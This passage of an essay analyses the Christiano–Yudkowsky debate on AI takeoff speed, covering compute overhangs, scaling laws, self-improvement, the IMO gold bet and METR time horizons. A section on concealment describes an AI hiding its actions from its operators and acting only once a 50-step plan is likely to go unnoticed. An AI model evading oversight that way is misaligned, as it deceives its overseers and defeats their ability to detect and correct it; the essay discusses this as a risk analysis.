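Christiano answered such worries the same way he answered the one about Go, by arguing that large jumps happen in neglected areas. In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he predicted that AI developers would spend so much that the supply of skilled workers, rather than money, would limit them. Once companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars, it would be hard for anyone to pull ahead by spending more.

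He also said that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total investment jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year. His case against a jump therefore depends on spending rising in steps that are small compared with what developers have already spent.

Jones put Google's yearly capital spending at about $20 billion in 2020. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is about a tenfold rise in six years, or nearly 50% a year. These figures are only a rough guide to training budgets, because the same data centres also run models for customers and support Google's other products, and developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run.

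A hundredfold jump in compute is much harder now than it was in 2020. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute, a model trained with 100 times as much would have cost about $500 million in 2020, or 2.5% of one large company's capital spending. If a leading model now costs $1 billion to train, one with 100 times the compute would cost $100 billion at the same prices, about half of Alphabet's infrastructure budget for the year. A government could still pay for that, but the training run would need so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders would probably notice.

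Yudkowsky argued that total investment was the wrong thing to look at, because new technologies often come from places where few people are investing, even inside a large and rich field. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of similar size and resources was building a system like it. In the same way, AI companies could together spend a trillion dollars while the decisive system came from an odd prototype outside the main line of work. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it.

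That is a gap in Christiano's argument, though GPT-3 narrowed it for large language models by leading nearly every large developer to invest in them. If those models and their descendants lead to general AI, a sudden surge is less likely than in 2020 because the money is already there. The earlier underinvestment remains if general AI comes from another approach.

### Many copies of a finished model

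In comments on the same post, Gwern described another stock of unused resources, which he called the "neural net overhang". A neural network takes far more computation to train than to run, so anyone with enough hardware to train one can run a very large number of copies as soon as training ends.

Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, so the compute used for training could generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes that about 900 billion. If training took a month, the same chips could then run about 35,000 copies for a month, each producing ten tokens a second, which is faster than anyone types. In practice there would be fewer copies, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

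One reader was reassured by the high cost of training, reasoning that it would keep a system from retraining itself quickly enough for runaway self-improvement. Gwern replied that the system would not need to repeat the expensive initial training. GPT-3 could already learn tasks from examples in its prompt, and developers can adapt a trained model to a related task for a small fraction of the original cost. They can also train a much smaller model to imitate it.

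Having 35,000 copies of GPT-3 changed little, because one copy could not do much unsupervised work. Once a model is good enough to do a whole job, the number of copies that can do it could go from zero to tens of thousands in the time it takes to reassign the chips, even if the model is only slightly better than its predecessor.

Since DeepMind showed that models should train on more text for their size, training compute has grown even larger relative to the compute needed to generate each token. The compute used to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens could run it for about 4.2 trillion. But recent models also spend a lot of compute on each answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, in the firm's tests, Google's model of that name averaged 62,000 tokens per task, so a given amount of compute covers fewer tasks than the token count suggests.

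### The size of the step between models

As Harris had noted, a developer can also turn a gradual rise into a jump by skipping intermediate models. Suppose again that success at some task rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, somewhat faster than it did between GPT-3 and PaLM, the rise takes about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years). Observers see less of that rise if developers train new models less often.

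| Compute relative to the previous model | Success rates of successive models | Time between models at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10%, 29%, 61%, 85% | 6 months |
| 4 times | 10%, 61%, 96% | 1 year |
| 10 times | 10%, 90% | 20 months |
| 100 times | 10%, 99.9% | 3 years 4 months |

The last row becomes dangerous if a developer doesn't wait for ordinary growth. A company that suddenly spends 100 times as much could cover more than three years of that growth in one training run. Compute increased by at least that factor from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The starting success rate might also be much lower than 10%. A model with a tenth of the compute of the first column's starting model would succeed about once in 700 attempts, and a model with 100 times that compute would succeed 90% of the time.

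Christiano predicted that the usefulness of AI programming tools would rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". For safety, this claim is weaker than it sounds, because people outside the company building the tools experience the steps between releases, not the gradual progress behind them.

The same advance can look larger or smaller depending on which models an observer follows. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines results from many tests. Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30, so someone who followed only Google's larger models saw a leap of 23 points. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 41, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so Argon brought Google level with a rival and did not move the field ahead.

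When several companies release models at different times, capabilities advance in smaller steps across the field than at any one company. Scaling laws also make surprises less likely, because developers who use them first train a series of smaller models that they can test. Outsiders can still face a sudden jump if a company keeps a much stronger model to itself, or if nobody tests the smaller models for the relevant ability.

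### When 95% of the technology has little effect

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff depends on the claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Yudkowsky called this a "massively invalid reasoning step" in his 2021 commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. He accepted that there is always some earlier version, but he thought gradualists kept assuming that a system with 95% of the technology would have at least 10% of the impact, and he had trouble thinking of a clear case where that was true. He argued that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower.

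His most important example for safety is concealment, where a slight improvement in an AI's ability completely changes its behaviour. Before there is an AI that can act while hiding everything from its operators, there will be one, perhaps only two hours earlier, that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions. The earlier AI will not try anything, because it would expect to get caught, but the later one will act.

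Suppose, for example, that a plan takes 50 separate actions and discovery of any one of them ruins it. If each action has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has about an 8% chance. If each has a 99.9% chance, the whole plan has about a 95% chance. An AI that acts only when it is likely to succeed would do nothing at the first level and carry out the plan at the second. Its operators would have seen no failed attempts in between, so they could infer little from the absence of trouble.

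Yudkowsky also thought laws and institutions create thresholds. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. He expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI became powerful enough to bypass such obstacles. If he is right, the four-year doubling in Christiano's test will never happen, so the test can't provide a warning.

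Christiano replied that whatever the final system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing more slowly. He argued that if one system can "go foom" in a day, another could have done it in a month years earlier, and so would have gone first. He named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as areas where AI could bring large economic gains, and thought it unlikely that every country would prevent those gains. He added that if AI could end the world without warning, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear without warning, since both would involve a sudden jump in what AI can do.

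Christiano's reply works well for abilities that come in degrees. A slower version of an AI researcher is still useful, so a company would use it. The reply works less well for concealment, because the earlier system has a reason not to use its ability. Christiano could still answer that some earlier AIs will misjudge their chances and get caught, which would warn people. Whether this happens depends on how AI systems choose when to act, which neither loss curves nor benchmark scores measure.

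The scaling results therefore do almost nothing to rule out this source of a jump. Testing each step separately would help here too, because a tester who gives a model one action to hide can see the chance of it going unnoticed rise from 95% to 99.9%, provided the model tries its best in the test.

### A method that gains more from compute

Christiano asked Yudkowsky why a system should be able to end the world when nothing before it had earned a lot of money. Yudkowsky replied that this was partly because of regulation, and partly because such a system would be "the first thing that scaled with compute" or the first to have "the real core of generality". He imagined somebody combining the parts needed for general intelligence into a working mind, then making it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips. The larger mind might have more brainpower than its designers had put into creating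 it, and could use that brainpower to design a better mind.

A jump could still come from a new method that scales better than the old one, even though GPT-3 scaled with compute and no jump occurred. In the example below, the old method follows the 2020 scaling law, with an exponent of 0.05. The new method does worse in small experiments but has an exponent of 0.10.

| Compute | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method |
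|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 22 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

With 1,000 units of compute, the new method reaches a loss that the old method would need almost 50 times as much compute to match. If compute grows fourfold a year, the new method is nearly three years ahead. Loss falls smoothly with compute under each method, and the jump comes from switching between them.

A laboratory that compares the two methods only in small experiments will reject the better one, but if it fits a scaling law to each, it will see that the new method's line is steeper and can estimate where the lines cross. Fitting scaling laws, a practice that came out of the 2020 work, therefore makes this kind of jump easier to foresee, at least for loss. It also helps rivals recognise a good idea once they hear of it.

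Christiano thought the idea that a single system would be the first to scale was "bonkers". He said individual projects often start working suddenly when somebody adds a missing trick, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He didn't think even the Transformer had caused much of a jump in the scaling graphs. Yudkowsky then suggested that the decisive method might not do much better on existing tasks but might scale much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

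A jump from a better model design is hard to rule out, because scaling graphs cover only the designs somebody chose to test. Some evidence in 2020 already suggested that GPT-3's design was far from the best available. In the overhang discussion, Gwern cited a comparison in which a version of XLNet, a 2019 language model, did about as well on a few-shot task as a GPT-3 model more than ten times its size. This was one person's test on one task, so it shows little about how the two designs would compare at larger scales.

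The best evidence since then comes from reasoning training, which quickly produced large gains, but rivals reproduced it within months. A method that scales better now seems more likely to advance the whole field than to put one laboratory far ahead, unless its discoverer keeps it secret and has enough chips to use it immediately.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's original reason for expecting a very fast takeoff was that AI would improve itself. Christiano had argued that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of self-improvement don't behave so smoothly, and compared them to a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that there is a huge gap in what happens "between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and 1.001".

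The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting an atom. After n generations, the number of neutrons is the starting number times k^n. The table starts with 1,000 neutrons.

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 148,000 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 22 million |

A nuclear chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is below 1, and grows until something stops it if k is above 1. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, and a very small change in ability could move it past 1.

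The comparison has the same weakness as the bond equation Yudkowsky used in 2008, because it leaves out how long a generation lasts. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations, which pass very quickly. If an AI needed a week for each round of improvements, a doubling would take more than 13 years. At k = 1.1 it would take about seven weeks. Once k passes 1, the process grows instead of dying out, but a sudden takeoff also requires k to rise well above 1 in a short time, or each round to be very short.

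Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great self-improvement in a month, or even an hour. He reasoned by analogy with humans, who went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time by the standards of evolution. The analogy is loose, because the ratio between the pace of evolution and the pace of human history need not hold between research by humans and research by AI.

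### Shrinking doubling times

Christiano expected that AI would at some point make people and AI, working together, twice as good at making further AI progress. Doubling the speed again might then take another six months, and the next doubling three. He later gave the doubling times as 12, 6 and 3 months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
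| 2 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 6 weeks | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 23¼ months |

If doubling times kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Some limit, such as the time needed to make chips or run experiments, would stop the process before then. But Christiano's gradual picture still ends in extremely rapid change. It differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in the first year and a half, when anyone measuring AI progress could see it speeding up.

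Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on how to measure that speed. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task fell, or how quickly results improved when spending stayed constant. Yudkowsky doubted that either would measure anything important. He also asked what would count as doubling the speed of research if AI accelerated everything except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said he meant overall output, with all the bottlenecks that exist in practice, and that his prediction would be wrong if human gatekeepers always held output back.

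Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60% takes as long as before, so research goes only 1.67 times as fast. To double the overall speed, AI would also have to shorten the remaining work, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them.

Christiano allowed for one kind of sudden takeoff, which would come from another overhang. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started using it, all the delayed progress could arrive at once. So far, AI companies have instead used AI to speed up their research.

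### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Companies now use AI throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, says some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is on the way and could bring a rapid rise in ability, while others see an ordinary extension of existing tools.

The most direct account from a leading laboratory is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which concluded that AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal index of AI ability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

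According to The News International, AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Research did not speed up to match the increase in AI coding, which is what one would expect if the bottleneck is somewhere other than coding.

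On November 29, the same outlet reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help could be important to each new model without making the whole process much faster. That would resolve the apparent contradiction with the October report, but the pace may also have picked up since then. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show which is true, and a company has commercial reasons to describe its progress as fast.

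Faster coding does not help with some parts of research, such as choosing experiments. If AI chose experiments well enough for a laboratory to learn the same things with half the compute, the gain would equal doubling the compute for experiments, or about six months of growth if that compute quadrupled every year. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, so on his view such a gain would build up over several models.

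The evidence favours Christiano on one point. AI that is mediocre at improving AI exists well before AI that can do it alone, and companies use it widely. The evidence doesn't yet show the accelerating pace he described, and it would look much the same if Yudkowsky's chain reaction were still below its threshold. Measuring a whole laboratory's speed every few months could reveal the start of Christiano's sequence, but it would give less warning of a process that moved from just under the threshold to far above it between two measurements.

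### What the success of scaling changed

Scaling showed companies what they could buy with a sudden increase in spending, which created the risk of a jump that Jones worried about. As companies spent more, they removed much of that risk, but they also acquired enough hardware to run huge numbers of copies of any model they train. This overhang grows with their data centres. The case for one laboratory leaping ahead with a secret method became weaker, because known methods went further than most people expected and rivals quickly copied new ones. But the loss curves don't show when an AI could hide its actions or do research without help, so the arguments about concealment and self-improvement have changed little since 2008.

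These sources can also reinforce one another. Yudkowsky sketched a scenario to show that an AI's close predecessor need not have a large effect. In it, a laboratory first uses an AI to help build smaller systems. Its successor is substantially better at redesigning AI, and the excited developers give it ten times the computing time. If computing normally grew fourfold a year, that decision would skip 20 months of growth, just when the system had become able to use the extra computing time.

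## What was forecast at the time, and what happened

By November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought GPT-3 fitted his own view better, but neither could point to a public forecast he had made before it appeared. Christiano said he had joined the exchange to get Yudkowsky's predictions on record, so that they could have a better version of the argument in five years. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano should go on record too, as Amodei had before GPT-3.

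### Why there was so little to bet on

Christiano mostly expected trends to continue, and he found his own predictions boring. Yudkowsky thought trends might continue or break, so a list of trends that had continued would hardly count against him. Christiano objected that this left him no way to win. He said that if he listed twenty strange events and two of them happened, he couldn't tell whether to trust Yudkowsky more unless Yudkowsky had also given odds.

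Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a developer spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and he thought the dangerous period would come before anybody spent $10 trillion on a model. They did disagree about the economy, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only when the world had less than four years left. Christiano suggested paying him if, for example, output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. He admitted that any such rule was somewhat arbitrary.

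Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not. Christiano later wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Their theories differ most about the final stretch of a takeoff, so most bets that could pay out earlier test something less central, such as how often AI progress surprises people.

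Christiano recorded some forecasts that Yudkowsky had not disputed. He expected developers to train powerful systems mainly by having them imitate people over short stretches of work, then adjust them using a much smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. Companies built ChatGPT and the assistants that followed it in roughly this way.

### Extending GPT-3's own scores

*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 post, used the results in the GPT-3 paper to forecast how larger models would perform. It looked at 63 tests and judged, mostly by eye, how scores changed across the eight model sizes. On ten tests, including Word in Context and HellaSwag (picking a sensible ending for a short description), scores seemed to be levelling off. Scores on TriviaQA and several others were rising in a straight line, and arithmetic scores were accelerating. The post concluded that larger models would probably not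 improve much at about half the skills.

Eight points are too few to tell a curve that has levelled off from one that has yet to rise. One reader suggested that scores on the flat tests might jump at some larger model size, as arithmetic scores had. That is roughly what happened with Word in Context two years later, when PaLM did clearly better than guessing. On some other tests, such as LAMBADA, GPT-3 was already fairly close to the maximum score, so scores had to level off however capable the next model was.

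Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used a more careful method. OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed under the scaling laws of the time. The small models therefore performed better than they would have with the usual amount of training for their size, and a line fitted to scores against model size would rise too slowly. Finnveden instead plotted scores against loss and used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to work out how much compute each further fall in loss would take.

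He also put different tests on a common scale:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (highest possible accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For example, on a test with four options and a realistic maximum of 95%, a model with 60% accuracy gets (60 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 0.5. He then averaged the scores within eleven categories and gave each category equal weight. The GPT-3 paper had ten arithmetic tests, more than in any other category, and their sudden gains had made its overall average seem to accelerate. With equal weights, most of that acceleration disappeared.

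GPT-3's scores were in line with the trends from smaller models. Finnveden extended these trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves, and thought the S-shaped curves more sensible, though perhaps a little pessimistic. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute had brought nearly perfect scores, but thought 10,000 times might. He thought such scores more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times the compute, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He guessed that better methods and cheaper hardware would cut the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

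He thought models with such scores could easily be adapted to customer service, routine office work and help with research, but probably could not automate most of the economy. Because average scores had improved steadily, he was also less worried that scale alone would bring a great surprise, as long as most of AI's value came from being good at many things. He still thought surprises could come from narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick, from new algorithms, and from sudden increases in spending.

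He could first check his forecast in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, which it had trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) compares PaLM's scores with the S-shaped curves.

| Tests | PaLM's scores against the forecast |
|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | Above |
| Common sense and reading comprehension | In line |
| Sentence completion, Winograd schemas and general knowledge | Below |
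| Average of all categories | In line |

Finnveden called the average "amusingly right-on-trend" but advised against putting much weight on it. Google had not published PaLM's loss, so he had inferred it from the model's size and training text. Methods had presumably improved in the two years since GPT-3, which should have put PaLM above the trend. Eight times the compute is also a small increase compared with what his extrapolation required for nearly perfect scores. The result supports extending broad averages a short way ahead, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the curve.

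DeepMind's Chinchilla results then moved two common kinds of forecast in opposite directions. Forecasters who extrapolated benchmark scores had reason to expect a given score sooner, because a better balance between model size and training text improved performance for the same compute. But Cotra's forecast estimated the size of a transformative model by comparing it with the human brain, and the results implied that a model of a given size needed more training text. Finnveden calculated that this raised Cotra's median estimate of the compute required about 300-fold.

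### Sixteen per cent against eight

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a forecast they disagreed on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day and up to seven points per problem. A gold medal usually requires five complete solutions, though four are enough in some years.

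Christiano had said he did not expect AI to do especially well at theorem proving. Yudkowsky was more optimistic and asked what theorem provers should still be unable to do in five years. Christiano answered that a gold medal was significantly more than five years away. He was extrapolating from the results of the theorem provers of the time, and did not think they would get far enough even with easy improvements and a few orders of magnitude more spending.

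Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. He thought the field had a lot of untapped potential and might need only one enabling trick, as Go had needed the combination of neural networks and tree search behind AlphaGo. He thought the trick might already be in a paper he had not read.

Christiano put the chance of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to 2%, and put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at under 4%. When somebody pointed out that the Metaculus forecast was 8%, Yudkowsky doubled that figure and said "at least 16%".

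Christiano then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very good theorem prover would have done. He thought gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. He had forgotten how often four solutions were enough for gold. Programs could already solve many geometry problems and some inequalities by mechanical methods, and developers would get a fresh try each year. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for a harder condition, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

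In February 2022 he also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more, and smooth scaling less, than he had thought. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he warned that the bet was a weak test of whether progress is continuous. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, had almost no trend to extend, and was not worth much money, so a jump could happen there even on his own view.

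Yudkowsky also doubted confident negative forecasts more generally. He argued that people who say something won't happen within five years are right in most years, because it can happen for the first time in only one. They should be judged, he thought, by whether they change their minds in time. He thought nobody could reliably rule things out more than about two years ahead. He had once asked a gathering of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, which AI solved in the third year. Christiano said he could see further ahead when a trend was longer and more solid, and that four years was not especially far in a field with so little money behind it.

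### The results of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They took up to three days on a problem, longer than the contest allows. Readers of *AI achieves silver medal standard* immediately argued about how such a result should count in a bet.

Before the next contest, Christiano settled the terms and posted them on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* Developers had to finish the system before the contest and keep to the time limits. They could submit only one proof per problem, and only complete solutions counted. Traders put the chance of a gold at 45%.

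On July 21, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Olympiad coordinators had graded its answers by the same criteria they used for students. OpenAI had announced the same score for an experimental model. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), that model worked under contest rules, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost, and the Manifold question resolved yes.

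The harder condition was not met, so Christiano's 4% looks reasonable on that forecast. His rule treated number 6 as the hardest problem unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arranging things). In either of those cases, number 3 counted instead. In 2024, DeepMind's system solved number 6, but that problem was a functional equation, which counts as algebra, and number 3 was combinatorics. Number 3 was therefore the one that counted, and no AI had solved it. In 2025, number 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and no AI found the right answer.

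The models had some luck with the problems at the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Five of the problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached in that time. Five solutions were just enough for gold, so a more typical exam with two hard problems could have left both companies with silver.

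Earlier models had already shown some of this ability. In May 2025, Google reported that Deep Think had solved a problem from the American national olympiad rated 30 for difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, solved the hardest of the five easier IMO problems in one of four attempts and came close on two others. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals mainly showed better reliability, because the models had one submission per problem and left no gaps in their proofs.

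Progress came faster than either man's odds implied, but in visible steps, from silver to nearly gold to gold. These steps gave about a year's warning, which fits Yudkowsky's estimate of how far ahead people can rule things out. In 2025 Christiano said public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought he had overestimated the problems' difficulty because he had taken part in the contest and knew it well. He also thought Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they disagreed most.

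Christiano had mainly feared that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The systems that won gold were language models trained to reason. He had planned to shift towards a hard takeoff on the assumption that a gold medal would come from concentrated effort in a neglected field. But the largest AI companies were already competing to improve language models, which is a reason to make a smaller shift than he had planned.

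### How far one result should move anyone

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit. The table applies these factors to the odds held by someone deciding which of the two to trust.

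| Belief beforehand that Yudkowsky's view is the better guide | After the gold medal | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

The real shift should be smaller, because the calculation treats both men's quick judgements as the exact output of their theories. One reader said he would multiply the odds by about 1.05 instead of 2, which raises a belief of 50% only to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. If he had kept his original forecast of 4%, the factor would have been 4, and a belief of 50% would have risen to 80%. He had doubled that forecast after an afternoon of reading old exam papers, which halved the factor although he had learned nothing new about AI.

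The outcome of a side forecast also favoured Christiano. He had guessed that an AI that won gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, since Yudkowsky thought AI might jump straight past human level. Both companies' models solved five. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50%, this result would have moved the odds back towards Christiano by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and cancelled about two-thirds of the bit he lost. Yudkowsky never gave a figure, so nobody can score the comparison. But the forecast is more relevant to the takeoff dispute than the date of a medal is, because it concerns how AI moves through the range of human ability.

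Yudkowsky won, but he had only said that the event had at least about a 16% chance of happening. One reader of the 2022 post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given it a higher chance than that.

### Revenue from coding tools

Yudkowsky and Christiano also tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing programs. Yudkowsky said it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and expected jumps in its ability and imitators from outside. Christiano thought it was "still not useful", and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" until they made programmers much faster. Both forecasts fit what followed, because neither man had said how large an improvement had to be to count as a jump.

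Revenue is a firmer measure, and Christiano mentioned it in the same conversation as one way to track progress. A coding tool that earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled its revenue every year would earn $320 million in 2026. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. That is nearly eight times as much, and reaching it from $10 million in four and a half years would require revenue to grow about 3.4-fold each year.

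Claude Code's revenue went from nothing to billions in less than a year, but total spending on AI tools for programmers rose less abruptly because programmers were already paying for several others. A gradualist can cite these sales as further evidence that partly reliable AI is worth a good deal, at least in software, where few regulations limit its use.

The speed of the growth fits the gradualist view less well. Someone who had expected sales to double every year would have been far off within five years, even if no single month looked unusual. Sales of $2.5 billion are also less than 0.0025 per cent of world output, which is too small to settle Christiano's own test.

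### The length of task that AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced one of the most widely used measures of general AI progress, called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Some forecasters prefer the horizon for 80% success, which is shorter.

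A simple model helps explain why the horizon grows exponentially. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of T minutes is 0.99^T, which falls to one half at about 69 minutes. If the chance of a mistake drops to 0.5%, the horizon doubles to about 138 minutes. The horizon therefore keeps doubling at regular intervals if the chance of a mistake keeps halving at regular intervals.

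METR first estimated in early 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly three and a half months during 2025, followed by a big jump. A reader of the *Q1 2026 timelines update* estimated a doubling time of 125 days at 80% success, counting models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

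| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 125 days (80% success) | 7.6 times |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, showed a similar acceleration. Epoch found in late 2025 that the best scores had risen nearly twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before. In both measures, the faster progress overlaps with the spread of reasoning training, so a change of method is a likely cause, though rising budgets and the use of AI in research may have contributed.

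A bend like this is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. If progress doubles its speed, it gains one year on the old trend each year. For a single new model to be ten years ahead of a trend that doubles every seven months, its horizon would have to be about 145,000 times longer than the previous model's. A gradualist can point out that no model has come close to a jump of that size, and that the measure has risen through many models from competing companies.

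Yudkowsky's side can reply that nobody predicted the bend from GPT-3's curves, and that people who follow the field closely are still surprised. The Redwood post describes Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 as significantly above its author's expectations. The author then raised those expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded the new ones too.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve from here. If a model gets better at noticing and fixing its own mistakes, long tasks become only slightly harder than short ones, and each doubling of the horizon could take less time than the last. The next table compares a steady pace of one doubling every four months with a pace where the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

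| Time elapsed | Growth at a steady pace | Growth with shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 10 times |
| 26 months | 91 times | about 1,000 times |
| 40 months | about 1,000 times | no limit |

After a year the two curves are so close that ordinary measurement error can hide the difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says disagreement over this point can lead to vastly different predictions, so it has looked for other measures. One is revenue, but the group prefers to estimate how many times as fast software engineers at AI companies work with AI, subtract 1 to isolate AI's contribution, and see how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, for instance, the remainder would be 0.25, and two doublings would raise it to 1, which means they would work twice as fast.

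That is close to the point at which Christiano had proposed to start timing a takeoff, though he meant a doubling in the speed of all AI research, not just the coding.
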